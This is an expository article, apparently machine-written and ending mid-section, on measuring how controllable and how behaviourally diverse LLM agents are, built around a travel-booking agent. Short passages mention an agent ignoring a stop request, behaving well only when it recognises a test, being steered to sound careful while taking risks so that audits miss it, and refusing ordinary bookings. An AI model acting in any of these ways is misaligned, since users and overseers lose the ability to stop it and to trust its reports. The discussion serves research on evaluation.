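# Controllable LLM Agents and Diverse, Controlled Behaviour in Responsible Agent Design

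## What an LLM agent is and what can change its behaviour

A large language model (LLM) is a neural network that reads text and writes more of it, one token (a word or a piece of a word) at a time. An LLM agent is an LLM that runs in a loop. It reads what has happened so far, chooses an action such as a web search or a payment, reads the result, and repeats until the task is done. Companies use these agents to write software, serve customers and arrange travel.

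Most of these tasks can be done acceptably in more than one way. One agent might stop to check every payment while another never stops, and both can get a traveller to Berlin on time. Controllability, which many papers call steerability, is the degree to which a designer or user can set an agent's behaviour on points like this. Diversity concerns how many good ways of working are available, within one agent or across a group. Understanding both ideas requires a clear account of an agent's parts, because every method of control changes one of those parts.

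### The agent loop

A language model only writes text, so it cannot book a flight on its own. *Agentic Large Language Models* (Van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues, 2026) divides an agent into the model and a harness, the ordinary computer code that writes the prompt, calls the model, runs the tools and keeps the records.

OpenAI's *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* describes the cycle for Codex, the company's coding agent, and other agents follow much the same steps. The harness joins the user's request to the system prompt, a set of standing instructions from whoever deploys the agent, and sends the combined text to the model, which generates a response. If the response contains a tool call, such as a flight search with a date and two airports, the harness runs the search, appends the result to the text and sends it all back to the model. This repeats until the model produces a plain message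 for the user, which ends the turn. The message may contain the finished answer, but OpenAI points out that it may also be a question, so an agent can stop to ask the user.

The model keeps no memory between calls, so the text it receives at each step must contain whatever it needs to know about earlier steps. That text includes the agent's own earlier actions. The full record of one run, with its observations, messages, tool calls and results, is called a trajectory, and measurement of agent behaviour mostly starts from this record. The practice of mixing reasoning and action in one stream of text goes back to *ReAct* (2022), which prompted a model to alternate passages of reasoning with actions such as Wikipedia queries. On two tests, one of question answering and one of fact checking, this method did better than having a model produce actions alone.

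### The agent as a policy

Reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning that studies learning from rewards, has a notation that fits the loop well. A policy is a rule that gives each possible action a probability in each situation. Let $p$ stand for the prompt (system prompt and request together), $\theta$ for the model's weights (the numbers that training adjusts), and $h_t$ for the history up to step $t$, a list of observations $o$ and actions $a$:

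$$h_t = (o_0, a_0, o_1, a_1, \dots, a_{t-1}, o_t)$$

The agent is then the policy

$$\pi_\theta(a_t \mid p, h_t),$$

the probability of action $a_t$ given that prompt, that history and those weights. This merges two recent formulations. The policy in *Agentic Environment Engineering for Large Language Models* (2026) depends on the history, past rewards included, though an agent in everyday use rarely sees any rewards. *Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning with Augmented Step-Level Transitions for LLM Agents* (2026) adds a written instruction and takes the starting values of $\theta$ from a pretrained language model. Both use a partially observable Markov decision process, or POMDP, in which the agent acts step by step on its observations and never sees the full state of the world. A travel agent sees search results; it does not see the airline's seat inventory.

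What counts as one action is a matter of convention. In *Agent Lightning* (2025), a framework for training agents, it is everything the model writes in a single call. The probability of an action is then the product of the probabilities of its tokens $y_1, \dots, y_N$, each given the tokens before it:

$$\pi_\theta(a_t \mid p, h_t) = \prod_{i=1}^{N} P_\theta(y_i \mid p, h_t, y_1, \dots, y_{i-1})$$

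Some of those tokens may be reasoning that the user never reads. *Expanding LLM Agent Boundaries with Strategy-Guided Exploration* (2026) describes two steps, in which the model first samples a chain of reasoning and then samples an action given that reasoning. A change in how the model reasons can therefore change what it does, even with the same tools.

Multiplying over the steps gives the probability of a whole trajectory $\tau$:

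$$P(\tau \mid p, \theta) = P(o_0)\prod_t \pi_\theta(a_t \mid p, h_t)\; P(o_{t+1} \mid h_t, a_t)$$

The last factor is the outside world, here the booking site and the user's replies, and a designer has little control over it. Because the model samples its words, the same agent with the same prompt can produce different trajectories. Small probabilities also add up over a run. If an agent has a 5 per cent chance of paying for something without asking at each of ten independent steps, it will do so at least once in about 40 per cent of its runs ($1 - 0.95^{10} \approx 0.40$).

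### What an agent can do and how it does it

An agent's competence is whether it can complete a task successfully. Its behaviour is how it goes about the task or, in the notation above, which trajectories its policy makes likely. *A Battery for AI Propensity Measurement* (2026) makes the same distinction between capabilities (what a system can do) and propensities (what it tends to do).

More competence is nearly always welcome, but the best level of a behaviour for a task is often in a middle range, since an agent can search too little or too much. *Capabilities Ain't All You Need* (2026) criticises existing evaluations for not formally modelling this ideal range, and for confusing tendency with ability when test situations differ in difficulty. For example, an agent that books the first flight it finds may be hasty or may be bad at using the search tool, and one poor booking will often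 not show which.

An LLM agent can also fail to use an ability it has. Van Duijn and colleagues describe an experiment by Akata and colleagues (2025) in which GPT-4, now an old model, played a repeated game where two players want to pick the same option but disagree about which one. People usually end up taking turns. GPT-4 could predict this pattern when asked, but still picked its own preferred option in every round.

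An agent's behaviour depends on its memory, tools and setting as well as its model. Zhang, Feng and colleagues (2025), in *AI Agent Behavioral Science*, compare the model to a brain, which makes action possible without determining it. For *On the Behavioral Traits of LLM Agents*, Zhao, Gao and colleagues (2026) gathered 345,667 published trajectories from 80 models in 50 harnesses and drew a sample of 27,803. They subtracted the estimated effects of task and harness from every measured feature before comparing the models. They also checked the resulting traits against the models' answers to personality questionnaires. The average absolute correlation was 0.11, and none was significant after correction for multiple tests, so an agent's description of itself is a poor guide to what it does.

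### A travel-booking agent

The example used throughout is a user in Lisbon who has a conference in Berlin on 12 and 13 May. The user asks an LLM travel agent to get them there the evening before, find a hotel, spend up to €600, and go ahead and book. The agent can search for, book and cancel flights and hotels, and it can ask the user questions. Test environments are much like this. For example, the airline agent in *Communication Policy Evolution for Proactive LLM Agents* (2026) has tools for searching direct and one-stop flights and for making and cancelling reservations, plus a separate tool for asking the user questions.

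A behavioural axis is one observable way in which runs of the same task can differ. Three will do for the travel agent:

- how often it asks before a consequential action, meaning one that spends money or is hard to undo
- how many searches it makes
- whether it states its assumptions, the details it filled in because the user had not given them

*AgentHabit* (Song, Yang and colleagues, 2026) is a benchmark with 23 axes, which include close counterparts of all three. Current models show distinct habits on it.

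The following two runs are invented. In Run A, the agent searches once for flights and once for hotels. It proposes an evening flight and books it after the user approves, then does the same with a hotel. It assumes the traveller has only hand luggage but never mentions this. In Run B, the agent makes eleven searches over fares, departure times and neighbourhoods, then books the flight and hotel without consulting the user. Its closing message lists its assumptions: hand luggage only, one traveller, and a hotel within walking distance of the venue. Both runs end with the same flight and hotel, within the budget.

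| | Run A | Run B |
|---|---|---|
| Asks before a consequential action | 2 of 2 bookings | 0 of 2 bookings |
| Searches | 2 | 11 |
| States its assumptions | no | yes |
| Bookings meet the request | yes | yes |

Scoring only the final bookings gives both runs full marks. Neither run is more careful in every way. In Run B, a traveller with a suitcase learns late, but perhaps in time to cancel, that the fare does not cover it, while in Run A they find out at the airport. Song and colleagues describe a similar problem, in which someone who relies on public transport books a room from a travel plan and only then discovers that the plan assumes a car.

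Run B is acceptable here because the user said to go ahead, but some settings would rule it out. In *τ²-Bench* (2025), a test of customer-service agents, the airline's written policy requires the agent to list the details and get an explicit yes before it changes anything in the booking database. Run B would break that rule no matter how good its flight was.

### Where a designer can step in

The easiest way to change an agent's behaviour is to edit the prompt, $p$. Adding a line such as "ask before every payment" shifts the action probabilities for as long as the line stays in the text, without changing the weights. But wording can also have unintended effects. *On the Brittle Foundations of ReAct Prompting for Agentic Large Language Models* (2024) traced ReAct's gains to the similarity between the worked examples in the prompt and the task, and found that changes as small as using synonyms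 in those examples could disrupt the results.

Training changes the weights, $\theta$. It takes more resources than editing text, and its effects carry over to every use of the model, including tasks the designer did not have in mind.

Activations are the numbers that pass from layer to layer while the model runs. *Represented but Not Used* (2026) describes the model as forming a hidden representation of the current observation and the history at each layer, which gives rise to the policy over actions. Activation steering changes the action probabilities by adding to that representation during the run, without a new prompt or new weights. It requires access to the model's internals, which customers who rent a model over the internet generally don't have.

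Finally, the harness can have the model propose several actions, score them for the wanted behaviour and carry out only the best. Van Duijn and colleagues describe harnesses of roughly this kind, in which one model generates possible steps under one prompt and evaluates them under another. The harness can only choose among the actions the model proposes. If each proposal has a one in five chance of including a question to the user, eight independent samples have an 83 per cent chance of containing at least one such proposal. If each has a one in a hundred chance, that falls to 8 per cent.

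*ControlLM* (Weng, He and colleagues, 2024) sorts earlier work on controlling language models under nearly the same headings, but uses "decoding", the stage at which a model picks its tokens, in place of "selection". A harness can also withhold a tool, but that removes an action, whereas control as used here sets how and how often the agent takes it.

### Three ways to train the weights

Pretraining sets a model's weights by training it to predict the next token in a huge body of text. The methods below adjust the pretrained model further.

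Supervised fine-tuning trains the model to reproduce example responses. For an agent the examples are trajectories, and training raises the probability of each example action $a_t^*$ given the example history before it:

$$\max_\theta \sum_t \log \pi_\theta(a_t^* \mid p, h_t^*)$$

According to van Duijn and colleagues, this is the stage when models learn to use tools and companies give a customer-service bot its tone of voice. To get a travel agent that asks before paying, a designer would collect many runs like Run A and train the model on them. The model copies everything in the examples, though, so it would also learn to search twice and say nothing about luggage. It also learns only from the histories in the examples. In use, the history fills up with the agent's own actions, and one odd step can lead it into situations that no example covered.

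Preference optimisation works from comparisons. Someone, or another model, marks one of two responses as better, and training raises the probability of the preferred response relative to the rejected one. One route first trains a separate reward model on the comparisons and then optimises against it. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) skips the reward model and minimises

$$-\log \sigma\!\left(\beta \left[\log\frac{\pi_\theta(\tau^+)}{\pi_0(\tau^+)} - \log\frac{\pi_\theta(\tau^-)}{\pi_0(\tau^-)}\right]\right)$$

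Here $\tau^+$ is the preferred run and $\tau^-$ the rejected one, $\pi(\tau)$ is the product of a policy's action probabilities over the run, and $\pi_0$ is the model before this training. The function $\sigma$ maps any number to the range from 0 to 1, and $\beta$ controls how closely the model stays to $\pi_0$. If a rater prefers Run A to Run B because the agent asks a question in Run A, the formula doesn't include that reason, so the same update also favours making two searches over eleven and leaving assumptions unstated over stating them. A designer who wants to change behaviour on only one axis therefore needs pairs that differ on that axis and hardly at all on the others.

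Reinforcement learning trains an agent by letting it act and rewarding the results. It aims to maximise the expected sum of rewards, $J(\pi) = \mathbb{E}_\pi[\sum_t \gamma^t r_t]$, where $r_t$ is the reward at step $t$ and $\gamma$, a number between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less. Earlier uses with language models usually treated one response as the unit of training. The survey *The Landscape of Agentic Reinforcement Learning for LLMs* (2025) distinguishes this from the newer practice of training a model over a sequence of decisions, which can improve its planning, tool use and memory. A common method samples several attempts at one task, scores them with an automatic checker, and makes the actions in the better-scoring attempts more likely. If the checker scores only the bookings, Run A and Run B earn the same reward and the update favours neither. Behaviour on the three axes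 then drifts in whatever direction happens to help the agent succeed, unless the designer includes the axes in the reward, for example with a small penalty for each search beyond five.

### Earlier work on varied and adjustable behaviour

Researchers were looking for ways to find many good solutions, instead of one best solution, before language models existed. In evolutionary computation, they developed quality-diversity search, which keeps the best solution found for each kind of behaviour. In reinforcement learning, they trained sets of policies that solve the same task in different ways. Having several solutions is useful in practice. For example, a walking robot with several gaits can switch to another when a leg breaks.

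Researchers first varied the behaviour of language-model agents through personas, and by 2023 they were writing whole characters into prompts. *A Survey on Large Language Model based Autonomous Agents* (Wang, Ma and colleagues, 2025) describes profiles written by hand, generated by a language model from a few seed characters, or taken from data about real people. The best-known case is Generative Agents, whose characters each had a name, objectives and relationships with the others. Zhang and colleagues recall that such agents, placed in a virtual village, developed daily routines and organised a Valentine's Day party. Wang and colleagues warned that generated profiles give less precise control and can stray from the intended character. Such profiles also leave much of an agent's behaviour unspecified. Describing an agent as "an outgoing person", for example, does not determine how often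 it should ask before it pays.

ControlLM, from February 2024, was an early attempt at a dial. Weng and colleagues fed a model pairs of opposite statements, such as "You are always prepared? Yes" and the same question with "No", and averaged the difference in activations at each layer $l$ into a vector $V_l$ for the trait. During use they added that vector back in with an adjustable strength $\gamma$ (a separate quantity from the discount above):

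$$x_{l+1} = x_l + M_l(x_l) + \gamma V_l$$

where $x_l$ is the activation entering layer $l$ and $M_l$ is that layer's ordinary computation. They tested it on Llama-2-Chat 7B, a small model long since overtaken, with a 120-item personality questionnaire. Its conscientiousness score moved from 3.33 to 3.58, against a human average of 3.60, and its agreeableness from 3.25 to 3.66, exactly the human figure. Turning the conscientiousness dial left the other traits fairly steady, while some of the other dials moved their neighbours as well. These scores come from a chat model filling in a form. Given how weakly questionnaire answers tracked conduct in the trajectories that Zhao and colleagues analysed, it would be rash to assume that the same dial sets how often an agent searches or asks.

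## Controllability: what it means and how it is measured

An adjustable control like ControlLM's is useful only if it changes the right behaviour by the right amount. Checking this requires comparing the requested value with the value the agent delivered on each behavioural axis.

The delivered value comes from a behaviour descriptor, a function $b$ that turns a trajectory $\tau$ into a number. For the travel agent, $b$ might return the approval rate, meaning the share of consequential actions that the agent put to the user first. Runs differ, so the value to report is an average over many of them. If $p_r$ is a prompt that requests the value $r$, the obtained value is

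$$y(r) = \mathbb{E}_{\tau \sim P(\cdot \mid p_r,\, \theta)}\,[\,b(\tau)\,]$$

Controllability on that axis is how closely $y(r)$ follows $r$. A request can come through training or activation steering instead of the prompt.

An agent can follow requests well in one respect and badly in another, so it helps to separate four properties:

- **Reachable range:** the distance between the lowest and highest values that a designer can get.
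- **Calibration:** how closely the obtained value matches the requested one.
- **Side effects:** changes on axes that nobody asked to change.
- **Stability under rewording:** how little the obtained value moves when the same request comes in different words.

### A worked example

Suppose a designer asks the travel agent for approval rates of 0, 0.5 and 1. The middle request might tell the agent to ask before any payment above €150, if about half of its payments exceed that sum. The designer runs the agent many times at each setting and gets these invented results:

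| Requested approval rate | Obtained approval rate | Error | Searches per task |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 4 |
| 0.5 | 0.6 | 0.1 | 6 |
| 1 | 0.9 | 0.1 | 9 |

The reachable range is 0.9 − 0.2 = 0.7. None of these requests makes the agent always ask or never ask. The best-fit line through the three points has a slope of 0.7, so raising the request by 0.1 raises the approval rate by about 0.07. The mean error is 0.13.

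Range and slope happen to agree here, but they measure different things. An agent that got the requests backwards and delivered 0.9, 0.6 and 0.2 would have the same range of 0.7, but a slope of −0.7 and a mean error of 0.6. Slope can mislead too, since an agent that always overshot by the same amount would have a perfect slope of 1. *Signatures of Steerability in Activation Space of Language Models* (Bhattarai and Alhanai, 2026) measures steerability as the fitted slope of the model's preference for the wanted answer against the strength of activation steering. Because steering strength has no natural unit, this slope measures how strongly a model responds, but not whether it delivered what someone asked for.

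The designer also needs enough runs to distinguish a real miss from chance. If the 0.6 in the middle row came from 20 independent payments, its standard error would be about 0.11, and the 0.1 difference from the target could easily be due to chance.

The rise from 4 searches to 9 is a side effect. It might be harmless or even welcome, but it adds time and expense, and the designer would never have noticed it without counting searches. *Steering Safely or Off a Cliff?* (2026) distinguishes damage to a model's general abilities from changes in properties close to the target. For example, a travel agent that asks more often might also begin to refuse ordinary bookings.

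All these figures come from one wording of each request. If a paraphrase of the middle request gave an approval rate of 0.35 instead of 0.6, that difference would be larger than the average calibration error, and the designer could not rely on the table for other phrasings.

The choice of descriptor also matters. An agent that asks before buying a €12 train ticket but books a €300 hotel without asking has the requested approval rate of 0.5. A designer who cares about large sums should count only large payments, or weight each payment by its price.

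### How controllability differs from neighbouring ideas

Benchmarks of instruction following usually score whether a response satisfies the instruction given. An agent that asks before every payment gets full marks on "always ask before paying", even if no instruction can make it stop asking and its reachable range is therefore zero. Measuring controllability requires testing the same agent with many different requests, including ones that users rarely make.

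A controllable agent can still refuse requests, so controllability is different from obedience, which means doing whatever one is told. For example, the company that runs the travel agent might let users choose any approval rate from 0.5 to 1 and have the agent refuse requests for a lower rate. Users could then choose from a smaller range of rates than the company can.

Corrigibility is safety researchers' term for an agent's willingness to let people stop, change or retrain it. An agent could hit every requested approval rate and still carry on booking after the user tells it to stop.

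Containment uses sandboxes, monitors and restricted permissions to prevent harm even if a model is working against its operators. For example, a spending cap at the bank works even if the agent ignores every instruction. Researchers who work on containment often call it "AI control", which is easy to confuse with controllability. Measurements of controllability, by contrast, depend on the agent behaving in use as it did in testing, so a good score would mean little if the model behaved well only because it had recognised the test.

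### Which values a model can reach

Control theory, the branch of engineering that deals with driving systems such as aircraft to a target state, has precise definitions for some of these properties. Cheng, Amo Alonso and colleagues (2026), in *GenCtrl*, adapted them to generative models. The team, from Apple, Universitat Pompeu Fabra and Stanford, treats a conversation as a system. It starts from an opening prompt $x_0$, the user sends inputs $u_0, u_1, \dots$, and a scoring function gives the model's output at turn $t$ a value $y_t$. The reachable set contains every value that some sequence of inputs can produce:

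$$\mathcal{R}(x_0, t) = \{\, y : \text{some inputs } u_0, \dots, u_{t-1} \text{ give } y_t = y \,\}$$

A system is fully controllable over a set of values if it can reach all of them from every opening. The experiments require this for only 90 per cent of openings and allow a margin of error for scores on a continuous scale.

Nobody can try every input, so the method samples them. Divide the scale into $N$ bins and ignore any bin that the model hits with probability below $p$. The chance that $m$ independent samples all miss one of the remaining bins is at most $(1-p)^m$, so the chance of missing any of them is at most $N(1-p)^m$. Keeping that below $\delta$ requires

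$$m \ge \frac{\log(\delta/N)}{\log(1-p)}$$

With ten bins and both $p$ and $\delta$ at 0.05, this comes to 104 conversations from a single opening. The method then repeats this from other openings and keeps only the values it reached from all of them. It needs no access to the model's internals.

A model may be able to produce every value of an attribute without producing the one the user requests. If it wrote formal text when asked for casual text and casual text when asked for formal, both values would still count as reachable. Cheng and colleagues therefore measure calibration separately, using correlations and the mean absolute error between request and result. In one of their tests, two image generators could reach every level of colour saturation, but the correlation between the requested and produced levels stayed below 0.1.

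Their main language test asks a model for a story with a given formality between 0 and 1, and a trained classifier scores the story. If the story misses the target, the user's next message gives the requested and actual scores and says whether the story was too formal or too informal. This continues for up to five turns. Without worked examples in the first message, none of the three models covered the whole scale, and all leaned towards formal text. With five examples, Qwen3-4B and Gemma3-4B covered it by the fifth turn, but SmolLM3-3B did not. Qwen3-4B was the best calibrated, with a median error of 0.09.

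Even with such explicit feedback, the models often overshot their targets. In one conversation, the user asked for 96.31 per cent formality, and Qwen3-4B wrote "Kindly proceed to the designated location at once", which scored above 99. When the user replied that this was too formal, the model replaced "at once" with "immediately", then with "without delay", and then went back to its earlier sentence. These misses fell within the experiment's tolerance of 0.1, but the model made no progress even though it had all the information it needed to correct them.

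Controllability also varied sharply between axes, so a designer can infer little about one axis from tests on another. Qwen3-4B covered the entire formality scale but reached only 7 per cent of the range when asked for a sentence with a given average word length, sometimes falling back on stock sentences about a cat on a mat. Gemma3-4B reached 61 per cent of the word-length range.

High average accuracy can hide a failure of control. In the simplest task, producing an even or an odd number, SmolLM3-3B was highly accurate overall but was not classified as controllable, because its behaviour depended on how the conversation had opened. This resembles instability under rewording, except that the openings were unrelated to the task. Similarly, a travel agent could follow "ask before paying" in most conversations but ignore it after certain kinds of small talk.

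All three models are small. Across Qwen models from 0.6 to 14 billion parameters, coverage of the formality scale kept growing with size, but calibration improved little beyond 4 to 8 billion. Without examples, the 14-billion-parameter model still missed by about 0.25 on average, compared with 0.33 for random answers. These results do not show how much improvement larger models would bring. The guarantees also hold only for the openings, inputs and scoring function that the tester chose, and the number of samples needed grows quickly when a test covers several attributes at fine precision. None of the tasks involved tools or long runs.

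### Missing the target and moving something else

Cheng and colleagues' language tests scored one attribute at a time, so they could not detect side effects on other attributes. *A Course Correction in Steerability Evaluation* (Chang, Schnabel and colleagues, 2025) introduces a measure that can. It represents the starting text, the requested text and the result as points $z_0$, $z^*$ and $\hat z$ in a space with one dimension for each attribute. The steering error is the distance $\lVert z^* - \hat z\rVert$, which the method splits into two parts.

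Miscalibration is the error along the direction of the request, divided by the length of the requested move. Orthogonality is the sideways part of the actual move, divided by the length of that move:

$$\text{miscalibration} = \frac{\lVert (z^* - \hat z)_{\parallel} \rVert}{\lVert z^* - z_0 \rVert}, \qquad \text{orthogonality} = \frac{\lVert (\hat z - z_0)_{\perp} \rVert}{\lVert \hat z - z_0 \rVert}$$

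The symbols $\parallel$ and $\perp$ mark the components parallel and perpendicular to the request. An orthogonality of 0 means there were no side effects, and a value of 1 means that all of the change was unrequested.

The same formulas work for the travel agent. In the first row of the earlier table, it starts with an approval rate of 0.2 and 4 searches. The request is for an approval rate of 1 with no change in searches, and the agent delivers 0.9 and 9 searches. If 20 searches count as 1 on the search axis, the requested move was (0.8, 0) and the actual move was (0.7, 0.25). Miscalibration is 0.1/0.8, or about 0.13, and orthogonality is about 0.34. If 10 searches count as 1 instead, orthogonality rises to 0.58 for the same behaviour. Side-effect scores therefore mean little until the scales are fixed. Chang and colleagues fixed theirs by rescaling the middle 95 per cent of values in their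 source texts to run from 0 to 1.

The test asks models to rewrite texts. It uses fixed rules to measure reading difficulty, formality, variety of vocabulary and length, so a faulty judge cannot distort the result. The version for the 2026 AAAI conference has 64 source texts with 32 goals each, for a total of 2,048, and each goal involves changing three of the four attributes. The goals are spread evenly across the range of possible requests, so an unusual request such as "more formal but shorter" counts as much as a common one.

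The largest Llama model, Llama-3.3-70B, had a median steering error of 0.452, against 0.770 for a baseline that picked levels at random. Larger models were better calibrated. Within the Llama 3 family, median miscalibration fell from 0.667 at 8 billion parameters to 0.455 at 70 billion. Side effects hardly improved, and the best median orthogonality was 0.718, or a move about 46 degrees away from the requested direction.

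Much of this came from attributes that tend to occur together in ordinary writing. When asked to make a text harder to read, with no mention of formality, Llama-3.3-70B usually made it more formal as well. Its median error was 0.404 when the request moved both attributes in the same direction and 0.535 when it moved them in opposite directions. An agent's habits may be linked in a similar way. If asking questions and searching thoroughly both accompany careful work in the training data, a request for one could also increase the other, as it did in the invented table.

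Chang and colleagues also tried to fix the problem. More detailed prompts improved calibration for Llama-3.1-8B but left severe side effects. Sampling several rewrites and keeping the one closest to the goal worked better. With four attempts per request, this small model reached an error of 0.404, slightly below GPT-4.1's 0.429 with one attempt. The model could evidently produce good rewrites, but it rarely did. Each doubling of the number of attempts lowered the median error by at most 0.031.

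In a simpler version of the task with two attributes, reinforcement learning cut Llama-3.1-8B's mean error from 0.300 to 0.119. Nearly all of the gain came from calibration, since average orthogonality, which measures side effects, went from 0.147 to 0.160. The low starting figure is misleading because, before training, the model returned the source text unchanged for 13 per cent of requests, which produced no side effects. Rewarding low orthogonality alone made this worse, lowering orthogonality to 0.025 while raising miscalibration to 1.463. Side effects therefore have to be assessed together with range and calibration, because the least responsive agent will otherwise appear to be the best.

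The test covers only single rewrites by models from 2025 and earlier, and part of the miscalibration may come from words like "slightly" and "much", which don't specify an exact amount. The separation has remained useful for measurement. *Does Steering Break Your Model?* (2026) also scores side effects separately from success on the target, and *How Controllable Are Large Language Models?* (2026) reports that control weakens as requests become more specific.

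### An agent that calls itself cautious

Suppose a designer adds "you are a cautious assistant" to the travel agent's system prompt. When the user asks about its habits, the agent says it always checks before spending money. It then books the flight and the hotel without asking the user anything.

Once the designer names the axis, the definition makes clear whether this agent is controllable. The persona changed how the agent describes itself but not its approval rate. A designer might want to control self-description, for example in a game character, but controlling it is no evidence of control over payments.

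Han, Kocielnik and colleagues (2025), in *The Personality Illusion*, tested how often models' answers to personality questionnaires match their behaviour. They gave 12 instruction-tuned models, from a small Qwen to GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, two questionnaires and a set of tasks from psychology. In one task, the model decides how many of 32 cards to turn over after being told that some earn points and others lose them. In another, it answers a moral dilemma and counts as sycophantic if it changes its answer after a user disagrees. Only about 24 per cent of the links between a questionnaire trait and a task were statistically significant. Of those, 52 per cent were in the direction found in studies of people, compared with the 50 per cent expected by chance.

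They then wrote personas into the prompt and tested whether each persona could be identified from the results. An agreeable persona was easy to detect from the questionnaire, with a regression coefficient of 3.95 on self-reported agreeableness. The coefficient on sycophancy was 0.03, which was not statistically different from zero. It ranged from −0.05 to 0.32 across three ways of writing the persona, so some wordings had an effect. Similarly, a persona with strong self-control did not change risk-taking in the card game.

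The expectations in these tests come from human psychology. Agreeable people may give way more often, but an agreeable assistant can stay polite and keep its answer, so the persona may have affected behaviour that the task did not measure. The largest Qwen model, with 235 billion parameters, was also an exception, as its trait–task links matched the human direction 82 per cent of the time, clearly above chance.

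In *Your LLM, Your Style*, Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026) found a gap with a different method. They wrote 3,200 scenarios in which a model must choose between two sensible courses of action, and compared its choices with its questionnaire scores on 20 behavioural patterns. The average difference was 22.7 percentage points, and one pair in five differed by 40 or more. Some of that may arise because questionnaire scores and rates of choices are hard to put on one scale. Surprisingly, the largest gap came from models often describing themselves as more impulsive under strong emotion than their choices were. Behaviour also shifted by 23.4 points on average depending on whether the model was deciding for itself, advising a user or carrying out a task, so even a behavioural measurement from one setting may not hold in another.

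A questionnaire and a card game are different prompts, however, and may put the model in different internal states. *Representational Control over Self-Report & Behavior Coherence in LLM Risk-Taking* (Kocielnik, Song and colleagues, 2026) addressed this with activation steering, adding the same direction to the activations, at the same strength, while a model filled in a questionnaire and while it performed a task. The experiment covered four open models of 7 to 8 billion parameters, two questionnaires and two tasks, which were the card game and a game in which each pump of a balloon earns more until the balloon bursts.

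They built the directions using nine methods from four families. They compared the directions' effects with those of random directions and required a difference of more than 3.5 standard deviations. The table gives the median effects in standard deviations.

| Source of the direction | Effect on behaviour | Effect on self-report |
|---|---|---|
| Descriptions of a risk-taking person | 0.7 | 6.6 |
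| Broad personality profiles | 0.4 | 8.9 |
| The model's own choices in the task | 42.1 | 1.8 |
| Instructions for the task | 6.2 | 6.9 (personality), 33.4 (risk) |

Directions derived from personality descriptions, whether broad or about risk, passed the threshold in 31 of 40 self-report tests but in none of 40 behavioural tests. Applying them more strongly did not change this. Directions derived from the model's own choices passed in all 16 behavioural tests but barely changed self-report. They kept only 7 per cent of their effect when applied to the other game, so even the most effective directions for changing behaviour gave little control over risk-taking in general.

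Task instructions such as "Flip as many cards as possible" seemed to change both. When the researchers removed components linked to surface features, mostly words about quantity, only 32 per cent of the behavioural effect remained. Kocielnik and colleagues conclude that much of the effect came from a shortcut. This matters to designers who want to instil a general attitude to risk, but less to those who only want more cards turned over, because a cue about quantity is then a legitimate part of the instruction.

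Combining a direction for behaviour with one for self-report shifted behaviour and self-report the same way in 91 per cent of cases. When the self-report direction was reversed, the models' reported and actual levels of risk were opposite in 69 to 89 per cent of cases, depending on the model. Someone with access to the activations could make a model sound careful while it took more risks, and an audit that relied on questionnaires would miss it. The study measured single decisions, so it does not show the effect over a run with many steps. The nearest evidence for whole runs is the weak link that Zhao and colleagues found between questionnaire answers and behaviour.

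Self-reports can predict behaviour. *Rethinking Psychometric Evaluation of LLMs* (2026) found that they do so substantially better when the questions concern a specific planned action and the task follows in the same conversation. But the model can then see its earlier answers and may simply be keeping to them. Training can produce a connection that doesn't depend on this. *Interim Research Report: Mechanisms of Awareness* describes a version of Gemma 3 12B trained on 288 multiple-choice examples to prefer risky or safe options. The model could afterwards report its own risk tolerance, which reproduced an earlier result by Betley and colleagues. Here training changed the behaviour and the self-description changed with it, whereas a persona prompt often changes only the self-description.

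## Diversity of behaviour: three meanings and their measures

Researchers who study LLM agents use "diversity" to mean three things. Run-to-run variation is how much repeated runs of one agent differ under the same instruction. A repertoire is the set of distinct, competent behaviours that one agent can produce when asked. Population diversity is how much the agents in a group differ from each other.

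An agent or group can have one of these kinds of diversity without the others. Suppose a travel-booking agent asks before paying in about half of its runs, whatever its instructions. Its runs vary a lot, but nobody can make it always ask or never ask. Another agent always asks when told to, never asks when told not to, and otherwise repeats itself exactly. It has no run-to-run variation, but its repertoire includes both asking and not asking. Now take ten agents from different companies, five that always ask and five that never do, whatever their instructions. This group is diverse even though each member has only one way of working.

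In *What Is Lost in Post-Training?*, Dierking, Shapira and Boehmer (2026) make a similar distinction for chat models. Default collapse is when a model's answers to neutral prompts concentrate on one perspective, and steerability loss is when instructions to take another perspective become less effective. Neither implies the other; for example, an assistant may suggest recipes with animal products by default and still switch as soon as it learns that the user is vegan.

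### How a repertoire depends on control

A behaviour belongs to an agent's repertoire only if some request reliably produces it. To make this precise, divide the possible behaviours into cells, such as "asks before paying and states its assumptions". With $b(\tau)$ as the behaviour descriptor of a run $\tau$ and $p_r$ as a prompt that makes request $r$, the repertoire is

$$\mathcal{B} = \{\, c : \text{some } r \text{ gives } P(b(\tau) \in c \text{ and the task succeeds} \mid p_r, \theta) \ge 0.9 \,\}$$

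The 0.9 threshold is a choice, and a designer who handles large payments might want a higher one. This definition is stricter than Cheng and colleagues' reachable set, which includes any value that some sequence of inputs can produce. Here the agent must also complete the task and show the behaviour nearly every time.

Better control can therefore enlarge a repertoire without teaching the agent anything new. The agent that asks in half of its runs already knows how to ask and how to book without asking. If a clearer instruction or extra training made it do either on request, its repertoire would grow from zero to two behaviours. Any test gives only a lower limit on the repertoire's size, because an untried request might reach another cell.

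### Randomness and variety of wording

The temperature setting controls how randomly a model chooses tokens. A higher temperature usually makes the text more varied, but the extra variety may be only in the wording. The travel agent could write its closing message in fifty different ways and make the same bookings each time. Similar wording can also describe very different conduct. "I can book this now" and "I have booked this now" differ by two words, but the first offers a booking and the second reports one.

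*Attributing Mode Collapse in the fine-tuning of Large Language Models* distinguishes variety in a model's single-token predictions from variety in its finished outputs, and reports that supervised fine-tuning and reward-based training affect the two differently.

The difference between varied wording and varied behaviour also appears in agents. In *Explicit Trajectory Diversity for RL-Based Post-Training of LLM Agents*, Fu, Cao and colleagues (2026) trained an agent for ALFWorld, a text simulation of household chores. They then tried two methods of discouraging the trained agent from reusing words. The average distance between its successful runs, based on the places it visited, rose only from 0.086 to 0.090 with one method and 0.087 with the other. Training that rewarded varied routes raised it to 0.132.

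The source of the variation also matters. The Kempner Institute's *Alignment Reduces Conceptual Diversity of Language Models* describes two ways to make one model stand in for a varied population. One is to raise the temperature, which relies on run-to-run variation. The other is to add details about each simulated person to the prompt, which relies on the model's repertoire because it works only if the model can change its answers to suit each description.

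### Measures of diversity

Each measure below takes a set of runs and returns a number. It can measure diversity in any of the three senses, depending on whether the runs come from repeats of one instruction, different requests or different agents.

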